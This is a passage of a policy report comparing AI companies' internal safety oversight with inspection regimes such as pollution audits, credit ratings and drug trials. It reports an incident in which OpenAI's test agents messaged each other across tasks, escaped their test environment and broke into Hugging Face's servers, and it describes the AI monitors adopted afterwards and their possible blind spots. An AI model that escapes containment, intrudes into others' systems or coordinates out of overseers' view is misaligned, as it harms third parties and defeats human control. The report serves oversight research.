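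The most common failure was in what the checkers could see. The shuttle's safety staff lacked the means to do their own analysis, NASA knew too little about Starliner, and JPMorgan's reviewers approved a model without finding its worst mistake. In each case, access to documents was only part of the problem. The checkers also needed the time, skill and equipment to test what they were told. SR 11-7 called this competence, and the six features leave it out.

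Funding was the clearest problem at NASA, where a programme could decide how much checking to buy. The power to block a decision mattered less than one might expect. JPMorgan's reviewers had it and gave way, while NASA's officials in 2006 lacked the final say but still took their objections to the administrator. Pressure can make a veto useless if the people who hold it must keep working with the team seeking approval.

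These comparisons cannot show how much the right to publish would have helped, because neither the shuttle's safety staff nor the bank's reviewers had it. The agency judges do have that right, and a company that loses before one of them can take the written reasons to court. The crew of Columbia had nobody outside NASA to appeal to, and did not know that the engineers had asked for pictures.

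## How much power do safety teams inside AI companies have?

OpenAI's internal safety reviewers can recommend against a release, but they cannot block it. The chief executive or a designee appoints the reviewers and makes the final decision. Above the chief executive, a committee of part-time board members has the authority to stop a release.

### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

OpenAI's own safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model has "High" capability if it could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It has "Critical" capability if it could create an unprecedented kind of threat. OpenAI promises to have safeguards in place before it releases a High model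 and, for a Critical model, during development as well.

Staff test each new model and report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, which consists of leaders from different departments. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group also reads a report on the planned safeguards and judges whether they reduce the risk enough. It can then recommend release, ask for more tests, or recommend stronger safeguards.

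Members serve one-year terms, and the chief executive chooses whether to reappoint them. The framework says the group cannot "filibuster", so the chief executive can decide without waiting for its advice. But the group has some influence. It approves OpenAI's descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm, and OpenAI promises to document its reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, which would make it hard for a chief executive to ignore a warning without employees finding out.

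### The board committee and the attorneys general

The Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board oversees these decisions. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* reports that its first members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several senior staff, so the committee was partly reviewing its own members' work. Altman left the committee in September 2024, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

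The committee gained firmer powers in October 2025, when OpenAI moved its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission. OpenAI's nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change on conditions, which Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by lawyers and advocates who had criticised the restructuring, examines one by one. Four of them matter most for safety decisions:

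- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require the company to reduce a risk, if necessary by halting a release.
- The committee's chair may sit only on the nonprofit's board, and at least one other director must do the same within a year.
- The company must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it reasonably needs.

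Kolter testified about the committee in May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He said that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more data had delayed other models, and that nobody had resisted. His testimony is unusually direct evidence that a safety body inside an AI company has used its power over releases. But OpenAI has not explained when or why the committee asked for the delays, so outsiders can't tell whether they lasted days or months, or whether they made the models safer.

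The committee also has few independent ways to find out what is happening. By September 2026, Not For Private Gain had found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff. Every nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board, and OpenAI had not yet named the second nonprofit-only director, who was due by late October. It also had not published the contract that gives the committee its powers, so it was unclear which decisions counted as "safety and security". NASA's safety staff had a similar weakness before the Columbia accident.

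### Anthropic's changing promise

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally required the company to put specified safeguards in place or pause if tests showed that a model had reached a certain level of dangerous capability. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher calls this the strongest safety commitment any leading AI company had made. In February 2026, Anthropic released a third version of the policy that dropped the promise to pause.

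Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Karnofsky's argument is worth taking seriously. If one test result can stop the company's most important project, everyone has a reason to hope for a result just below the limit. Without the automatic pause, testers can report a dangerous capability with less disruption to their colleagues' work. But an honest report only helps if it can change what the company does. Anthropic still publishes risk reports, so outsiders can read its reasoning, but its managers now have more freedom to decide how much risk is too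 much. Anthropic could also have reduced the pressure by keeping the pause and giving the decisive tests to people who had nothing to lose from a pause.

Kaplan's argument about competition is harder to answer, because a company that pauses alone may fall behind less careful ones. Under OpenAI's framework, if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may weaken its own, as long as it announces the change, judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and stays more protective than the competitor.

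Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust above its board. In *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation*, Caputo (2024) writes that the trust's members have no financial interest in the company and that its power was due to grow over time. The trust works mainly by electing directors, which could gradually change how Anthropic treats safety but is a slow way to stop a particular launch. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School, whom Caputo cites, doubts that structures like this can restrain the profit motive.

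### Do the frameworks yield to launches?

Gallagher writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies. The group alleges that when a safety commitment conflicts with shipping a model, companies usually ship the model. The table shows its four main examples.

| Company | Commitment | What the company did | Its explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Add safeguards against misaligned behaviour when a model is rated High for cybersecurity | Released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 with measures that might not appear to meet the standard | The rule was ambiguous and did not apply |
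| Google | Test again when an update brings meaningful new capabilities | Released a much stronger version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode in February 2026 without pointing to new published tests | Earlier tests still applied, and further tests had confirmed that it was safe |
| xAI | Do not deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK | Released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, one week after publishing the rule | The model was for coding |
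| Anthropic | Pause if it cannot meet the required safeguards | Dropped the promise in February 2026 | Competitors would not pause, and the rule put pressure on judgements about capability |

The OpenAI case depends on how one rule in the company's framework is read. The rule requires safeguards against misalignment, meaning behaviour that departs from what the developers intend, before a model rated High for cybersecurity is used on a large scale inside the company. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to which OpenAI gave that rating. OpenAI said it had meant the rule to apply only if the model could also act on its own for long periods, an ability it said it had no robust way to measure. Two outside commentators, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

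The framework's list of required safeguards contains no such condition, which supports the critics. But the description of the risk beside it does mention long-range autonomy, so OpenAI did not invent the connection. Even *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside analysis, says only that a High rating "probably" triggers these safeguards. The bigger problem is that OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and benefited from the interpretation. The rule may seldom apply if it covers only models with an ability that OpenAI cannot reliably measure.

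The other cases vary in strength. xAI set a numerical limit and then released a model that exceeded it. Gallagher argues that loss of control is, if anything, more of a danger when a model carries out tasks. Google may have run the right tests and only failed to publish the results. Google DeepMind (2025) describes a process that includes explicit decisions about whether a risk is acceptable, and publishing that decision for the new Deep Think would have answered much of the complaint. The Midas Project looks for broken promises and does not count the launches that followed the rules, so its examples show that companies can break their own frameworks but not how often they do.

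OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a second, thinner framework to comply with new laws. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* mostly covers models the company has released externally. Not For Private Gain calls it "watered-down", partly because it does not repeat the promise to stop developing a Critical model. It is stricter in one respect, because it counts a risk as severe if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Gallagher similarly complains that Anthropic's document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. Both companies' more detailed promises are therefore in their original frameworks, which are easier to abandon.

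### A board overruled and teams dissolved

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Most employees threatened to leave, and within days Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were gone. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without its staff and investors, who wanted him back. A safety committee that tries to halt an important model could face the same problem.

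In 2024 OpenAI closed its AGI readiness team and its Superalignment team, which worked on how to control AI much more capable than people. Rosie Campbell, a researcher on the AGI readiness team who left that year, testified in Musk's lawsuit that OpenAI had become more of a "product-focused organization", according to NeuronFeed's *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*. Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of the closed teams' research. In February 2026 OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team, a smaller group concerned with the company's founding purpose.

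Campbell gave an example in her testimony of how a company can bypass an internal review without overruling anyone. Microsoft released OpenAI's GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that Campbell did not consider the model itself a huge risk, but wanted OpenAI to set strong precedents before its technology became more powerful. Under questioning by OpenAI's lawyers, she agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's company, xAI. The jury in Musk's lawsuit sided with OpenAI.

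Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, at the end of July 2026 and divided its work among existing teams. OpenAI denied this and said that its research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. OpenAI had hired a new head of preparedness from Anthropic in February 2026.

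In both accounts, separate leaders now handle separate risks. This could improve the work, because a specialist in biology has little to add about cyberattacks. However, a danger that falls between two subjects may get less attention unless Jain has the time and staff to look for it. The closures show that management could dissolve a safety team whenever it chose, which makes it risky for a team to become too inconvenient. They do not prove that OpenAI did less safety work, since growing companies reorganise often.

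### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic and Meta models have also gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, but Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's incident arguably the most serious.

Its report describes several missed opportunities. In May, an OpenAI team noticed that agents working on separate tasks were sending each other messages, but did not understand why this mattered. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to a particular test and advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. After the break-in, OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

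Not For Private Gain concludes that the incident was foreseeable and avoidable. That is easier to say in hindsight, because staff probably saw many other alerts that came to nothing. But the agents had crashed an internal server, which was a serious warning, and OpenAI restarted the tests within days. It is unclear whether anyone told the board's committee about the earlier problems.

OpenAI was not about to release these models, so a veto over releases would not have prevented the break-in. The important decisions were how to run a test, whether to watch it and when to stop it, and fairly junior staff can make such decisions in an afternoon. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated on the training and internal use of its most advanced models, which it considered the riskiest work, and had not monitored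 every test in which models used tools.

OpenAI changed this after the incident. For its more capable models, it now monitors all tests and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) that involve tools. If the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are supposed to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, the tests continued because staff saw no need to stop them. The new rule reverses the burden of proof that Columbia's engineers had also faced. It also gives working-level staff some authority to stop work, although OpenAI has not said what happens if the research team disagrees with the safety team.

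The new system relies heavily on AI. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it works and pass anything worrying to automated investigators, which examine what the model did and the reasoning it wrote down. OpenAI is also investing in using its models to attack its test environments in search of weaknesses, and expects models to do most of its security work soon. People could never read so much material themselves, but they may see only what the automated system escalates, and that system may share the blind spots of the models it checks. Monitoring also uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so a research team in a hurry has a reason to want less of it.

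### Did safety evidence slow OpenAI down?

A few weeks after the break-in, test results did disrupt OpenAI's most important project. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, its next major model. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. It said the security work had caused "great cost and delays" to its research.

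This decision is good evidence that internal safety work can affect what a company does even when the company has to give up a lot. But OpenAI had just suffered an embarrassing public failure, so the decision does not show what its testers could have achieved under normal circumstances.

OpenAI's framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified the necessary safeguards. The company had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but had not done so when it rated Astra Critical in *Path to Astra* on 1 September. OpenAI described the safeguards in separate announcements, and it had let some work on Astra continue under stricter security. Whether this satisfied the rule depends on what counts as specifying a safeguard, which OpenAI again decided for itself.

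In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety framework. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document their safety arguments before continuing any major reinforcement learning run. This would move the checks closer to where the Hugging Face incident began.

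### The dismissal of three researchers

*The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed three people who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, and Jasmine Wang was a programme manager. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident. OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust.

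The three published a letter on 8 October. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that they denied leaking concerns about Astra to the press or doing anything wrong in their dealings with METR. They feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to justify giving outside evaluators less access, and said colleagues had become afraid to speak up.

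Korbak said OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that communicating with METR was his job. Balesni said the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He insisted that he had never shared its intellectual property. Wang said OpenAI's stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had been given access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it never did.

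On 9 October OpenAI replied that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company as saying the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said each of the three had broken its policies more than once, and that the problems went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In an internal memo, a research leader said the company strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. METR declined to comment.

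Nobody outside OpenAI can tell which side is right, because the company has not published its evidence. A developer needs to protect its secrets, and working on safety should not excuse a real breach. One of the researchers' fears has so far not come true, as OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on 16 November that METR and three other organisations would work inside the company. The dismissals may still discourage other staff, who have seen that a colleague can lose a job over contact with an evaluator and receive no written explanation.

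Worries about how companies handle safety extended beyond OpenAI. NPR reports that the Hugging Face incident contributed to the resignation of an Anthropic researcher, whose dire warnings about AI attracted lawmakers' attention. The researcher's complaint was about the direction of AI as a whole, so it is weaker evidence of how much power Anthropic gives its safety staff.

### Protecting the checkers

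Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, proposed in 2024 that AI companies borrow protections from independent agencies such as the Federal Reserve. The board would have to approve appointments to the Safety Advisory Group, whose members would be protected from removal and report directly to the board. A separate fund would pay for their work so that they did not depend on the company's growth. He would give the Preparedness team the same protections.

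He made the proposal because the board relied for information on people the chief executive had chosen. OpenAI's 2025 framework did not fix this. Caputo wrote that the earlier version let the chief executive choose the group's members after consulting the board, while the 2025 version does not mention consultation.

Caputo accepts several objections to protected reviewers. They would slow the company down and use money that could bring useful products to more people. American courts have also become more hostile to independent agencies, on much the same grounds. The crisis of 2023 suggests that even a well-protected body may lose if staff and investors support the chief executive. He therefore thinks companies would still need outside regulation.

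The October dismissals suggest that a company would have to protect many more people than the Safety Advisory Group, because the researchers who find a problem or talk to an evaluator are often not on a senior committee. Somebody other than management would also have to decide whether an alleged breach was real. Otherwise, the company could satisfy a rule requiring good cause simply by alleging a breach.

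Schuett has argued separately that AI developers need an internal audit team that answers to the board. Employees could also take their concerns to the auditors. OpenAI's committee would benefit from such a team, since it seems to have no staff of its own. An auditor could have asked in June 2026 which tests the company was not monitoring, and reported the answer to Kolter without going through Altman.

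The main objection is that internal auditors cannot stop a launch without giving up their independence. They may also lack the technical knowledge to question leading AI researchers. Gallagher adds that an audit achieves little when the rules are weak. She expects Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its legal framework, because she thinks the company designed it to be easy to satisfy.

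| Question | Safety Advisory Group today | Board's safety committee today | Caputo's protected reviewers | Schuett's internal auditors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints them? | The chief executive or a designee | The nonprofit's board | Management, with the board's approval | The board |
| Who can remove them? | The chief executive, by not reappointing them | The nonprofit's board | Management, but only within limits | The board |
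| To whom do they report? | The chief executive or a designee | The nonprofit's board | The board | The board |
| Can they stop a release? | No | Yes | No, but the board could | No |

The two proposals would work better together. Auditors could tell the board about a problem that nobody had reported, and protected reviewers could explain how serious it was without fearing for their jobs. The board would still have to be willing to act on what they said, and most of OpenAI's nonprofit directors also help run the company that would lose money from a delay.

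## Does it matter who chooses and pays the inspector?

Most companies that need an outside inspection choose and pay the inspector. In two industrial regions of the Indian state of Gujarat, Duflo, Greenstone and two colleagues took the choice and payment of auditors away from about half of the factories that needed a pollution audit. The auditors then became much more honest and the factories polluted less, according to *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

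### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory in the study's category hired a private audit firm, which visited three times a year, measured the pollution and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, the court required auditors to renew their certification every two years, barred firms from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row, and allowed the regulator to strike off auditors who filed false reports.

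These safeguards did not work. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were so unreliable that it hardly used them.

The experiment covered 473 factories in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed in the old system, and the rest had new rules:

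- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without notice, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

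To check how honestly auditors reported under the old system, the researchers also had the colleges repeat some of those auditors' readings. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of readings as within the legal limit, but 59% of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors also reported 73% of their readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, the auditors falsely passed about 29% of readings.

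The new rules cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they were more honest under the new one. This makes it unlikely that the experiment simply attracted better auditors. It also counts against the view that auditors closely involved with their clients find it psychologically impossible to be impartial, a view Duflo and colleagues attribute to earlier work by Bazerman and others.

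Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest factories discharged less into the water. The estimate depends partly on a few very high readings, and capping the top 1% lowers it to 0.11. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the utilities in more than 70% of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest reports therefore gave the worst polluters a strong reason to change, but gave the others little reason to do so.

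Duflo and colleagues cannot say how much each of the four changes contributed, because every factory in the new system got all four. The sample was too small to test the changes separately, and some might not work alone. For example, if factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with occasional repeat checks. Without checks, auditors could have taken the higher pay without reporting more accurately.

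Some separate evidence suggests that the bonuses had an effect. When they began, reported pollution in the new system rose by 0.26 standard deviations compared with the old system. But the researchers did not randomise the bonuses, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the rise.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that the auditors and the people checking them might collude if the system lasted longer than two years. Measurement is a bigger obstacle for AI. Evaluators may disagree about how to test whether a model would help someone build a weapon, whereas engineers can measure a chimney's emissions with the same kind of instrument.

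### Bonds, drugs and company accounts

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts. In 1974 Standard & Poor's (S&P) stopped charging the investors who used its ratings and began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Its rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier, so Moody's ratings of the same bonds are a useful benchmark. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) found that S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's before S&P's switch and no different afterwards.

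Jiang and colleagues estimated the average increase at about 20% of one rating category, which saved the issuers roughly 0.1 percentage points in interest. Ratings rose only for bonds where the conflict of interest was greater, such as those likely to bring S&P higher fees. The distortion was much smaller than in Gujarat, perhaps because investors could see which companies later failed to pay.

The higher ratings could have been more accurate, if S&P had been too strict before. *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?* (Mählmann, 2011) gives a reason to doubt this explanation for issuer-paid ratings in general. It found that companies with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than similar companies but did not default less often.

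The Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) defends the issuer-pays model. It argues that the model gives a stronger and less biased signal than the alternatives, and that lower-rated securities defaulted more often even in the mortgage markets that collapsed in 2008. But ratings can rank borrowers correctly and still all be too high. That would be a serious fault in AI safety, where a company needs to know whether a model is safe enough to release, not only whether it is safer than another.

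Having users pay the inspector can create a different bias. *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings* (Fazeli, 2020) found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Financial rules make some investors hold more capital against bonds rated as riskier, so these investors also benefit from generous ratings. A government that paid for tests of an AI model it wanted to use could have a similar interest in good results.

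In medicine, companies often pay for trials of their own products. The 2017 update of Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh and colleagues, reviewed 75 papers that compared these trials with others. Industry-funded studies were 27% more likely to report that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their methods looked no worse by the usual standards, and they somewhat more often kept patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment.

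The comparison does not prove that funding caused the difference, since companies may pay for trials of better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) dealt with this by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs with different funders. For instance, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor did better than Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Over the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

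Most of this gap arose because companies' trials were more likely to be published when their own drug did well. The gap shrank when Oostrom added unpublished trials. It was also smaller after medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance, although other things changed in those years too. An AI developer could produce the same bias, even with honest evaluators, by commissioning several tests and publishing only the favourable ones. A public register of planned tests would make this harder.

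Company accounts provide weaker evidence. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also sold it consulting services. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which restricted what else auditors can sell to the companies they audit and created a board to license, investigate and fine auditors. These changes applied to public companies generally and came at about the same time, so the effect of the consulting restrictions is hard to isolate.

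The reforms also left companies choosing and paying their own auditors. An auditor who can't sell consulting to a client still wants to keep the audit. Three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, supported making companies change auditors regularly, but Congress did not require it. When Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013, they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed outside auditors' incentives.

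### Four designs for AI

The main proposals for AI differ in how far they depart from Gujarat's old system.

| Design | Who chooses the checker? | Who pays? | What is supposed to keep the checker honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat's old system | The factory | The factory | The regulator's power to strike it off |
| Gujarat's experiment | The researchers, at random | A central fund | Repeat measurements, and later bonuses for accuracy |
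| Licensed verifiers | The developer | The developer | A government licence |
| Compulsory insurance | The developer | The developer, through premiums | The insurer's own losses |
| Supervised industry body | The industry body | Its members together | A government agency |
| Clearinghouse with pooled fees | The clearinghouse | Developers, through fees | Accreditation and government oversight |

### Licensed verifiers

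Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, has proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would decide what safety outcomes it wanted and license private verifiers to check whether developers achieved them. The verifiers would compete for developers' business. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay that the research group LawAI republished in 2026, explains the reasoning. Governments know less about AI systems than developers do, and fixed rules soon go out of date. Private verifiers could be closer to the technology, and competition would push them to improve their methods.

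The essay's objection is that developers would usually choose and pay the verifiers. Gujarat's auditors also had licences and competed for clients, but they did so partly by being cheap and lenient. The problem could be worse in AI because there are few large developers. A verifier with five clients paying equal amounts would lose a fifth of its income if one left.

Developers could also shop around for a verifier that will pass their model, which has the same effect as repeating a failed test. If three honest verifiers each have a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are unrelated, a developer that uses the most favorable of the three results has about a 49% chance of getting a pass (1 − 0.8³).

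Supporters of licensing can reply that Gujarat's regulator hardly looked at its auditors' reports, while a serious licensing agency would investigate verifiers and remove bad ones. Reputation might also help. In a companion study, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that, even in Gujarat, auditors known for accuracy could charge more. They think reputation works better where there are few auditors, but say recent American history suggests it is not enough without regulatory oversight.

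An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) defends licensed verifiers by pointing to the outside institutions that check aircraft, drugs and company accounts. But Boeing's own employees did most of the checking on the 737 MAX, drug companies fund most clinical trials, and public companies pay their auditors.

Some supporters accept that the way inspectors are paid needs to change. In *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, Fathom, a nonprofit that turned a version of the idea into model legislation, welcomes Anthropic's policy framework. The framework would combine licensing with pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators. With those additions, the design would be much closer to the Gujarat experiment than to the old system.

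### Compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers proposes requiring developers to buy liability insurance instead. A developer could still choose its insurer, but an insurer that underestimated the danger would lose its own money, while a lenient verifier might lose only its reputation.

In the earlier launch example, a developer that had to pay the full 1,000 for a failure would accept no more risk than society would. Insurance could turn that liability into a premium the developer pays before launching. If the premium equals the expected loss, it is 50 at a 5% risk of failure, and a launch worth 100 is still profitable. At a 30% risk it is 300, and the developer should not launch.

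This depends on the insurer knowing the risk. If it cannot tell a careful developer from a reckless one and charges both 50, the developer with a 30% risk still gains 50 by launching. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that insurers are in roughly this position with companies that use AI, because they cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised controls exist. It adds that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers could price risk but had no good way to make customers reduce it.

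Insurers can also refuse to take part. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a *Financial Times* report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked for government permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. If the law required insurance and nobody sold it, developers would have to stop work or the government would have to make exceptions.

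Advocates of AI insurance cite the history of fire insurance. Philadelphia's wooden houses often burned down in the 1700s, and owners did not bear the full cost of fires that spread. Trout, Dattani and Kvist recount in *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* that Benjamin Franklin helped found a fire insurer in 1752 that encouraged brick construction and better firefighting. A LawAI blog post, whose author works for an AI insurer, explains that an insurer covering a whole neighbourhood gains from fire prevention that no single owner would pay for. An AI insurer with several developers as customers might likewise pay for safety research that helps them all.

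The analogy works for frequent, moderate losses. But Philadelphia had many fires to learn from, and there may be no past cases of the worst AI disasters. An insurer also cannot lose more than it owns, so for a big enough disaster it has the same incentive problem as the developer. Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure such risks, with compulsory cover for developers of the largest models and premiums based on the risk. Trout concedes that even a government could not pay for an existential catastrophe. The government would also need someone to estimate the risk, and developers would have a strong incentive to lobby for a low premium.

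### A supervised industry body

American stockbrokers answer to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that the industry funds and the SEC supervises. Mark, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a similar body for AI, which could require expert red-teaming before every launch. Each developer would have a seat on its board, alongside independent directors approved by a government agency. Industry funding would let the body pay its staff more than the government could, and developers could lend it employees to help write the audit rules.

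The main attraction of an inspectorate run jointly by developers is that the same rules would apply to all its members, so a careful company would be less likely to lose customers to a careless one. No single developer could dismiss the inspectors. But the developers would sit on the board and help write the rules, and they might all prefer weak ones. The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also had common rules, and it did not make its members reduce pollution any faster. The nuclear operators' inspectorate seems to have done better, with a public regulator ready to step in.

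American accountants tried something similar before Enron. Their professional association, in consultation with the SEC, set up a Public Oversight Board to protect the public interest. According to an account in a letter to the Senate from the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, the SEC then worked out a new regulatory structure in private talks with the accountants' association and the five biggest accounting firms. The board asked to take part and was promised that it would be consulted, but the others only told it what they had decided.

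The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration is more positive about finance as a model. Its *Financial Assurance* calls private standard-setting overseen by a regulator "relatively effective" and lists audit oversight boards among the ideas that AI policy could borrow. Its example is the board Congress created after Enron, which has legal powers that the accountants' own board lacked.

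Mark answers the worry about capture by saying that all regulation risks it, and that technology companies already influence policy through opaque lobbying. A formal body would at least give the government and outsiders a defined role. That is a reasonable argument for preferring such a body to the present situation, but it does not show that the body would be stricter than a regulator with no developers on its board.

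### Pooled and public funding

The proposal closest to the Gujarat experiment comes from *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026). A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. Developers would no longer choose their auditors or control the auditors' pay. The proposal relies on private auditors partly because, in the federation's view, recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies.

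The fees would be voluntary, which is a serious weakness. Gujarat's factories had to join the new system. If AI developers could choose, careful ones might join while careless ones stayed out, and members could leave if the auditors became too strict. A voluntary system might still be easier to start, and it would give smaller audit firms income that did not depend on pleasing one developer.

Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* instead proposes giving the money to an independent nonprofit. The nonprofit would set minimum standards for assessors, such as experience in red-teaming and good internal security, and keep a list of approved methods. Industry would help write these requirements, along with academics and nonprofits. Developers know things that outsiders don't, but a company that cannot choose its assessor could still benefit if the approved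 methods are lenient.

AI testing can also cost far more than measuring smoke and waste water. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI paid for. A central fund would have to cover such bills or get free access from every developer on the same terms. If it copied Gujarat's repeat checks, it would also need to pay a second team to retest some models.

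Even a well-funded assessor may want a job with a developer. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises an independence standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, because the standard's employment check misses pending job offers. An assessor may also go easy on a developer to secure an invitation to test its next model. Random assignment would help with the invitations, as long as developers had to accept whoever the fund sent. The fund would need separate rules about jobs and about donors who own shares in AI companies.

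An independent auditor can still examine the wrong things. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much, and paying the auditors differently would not have broadened it.

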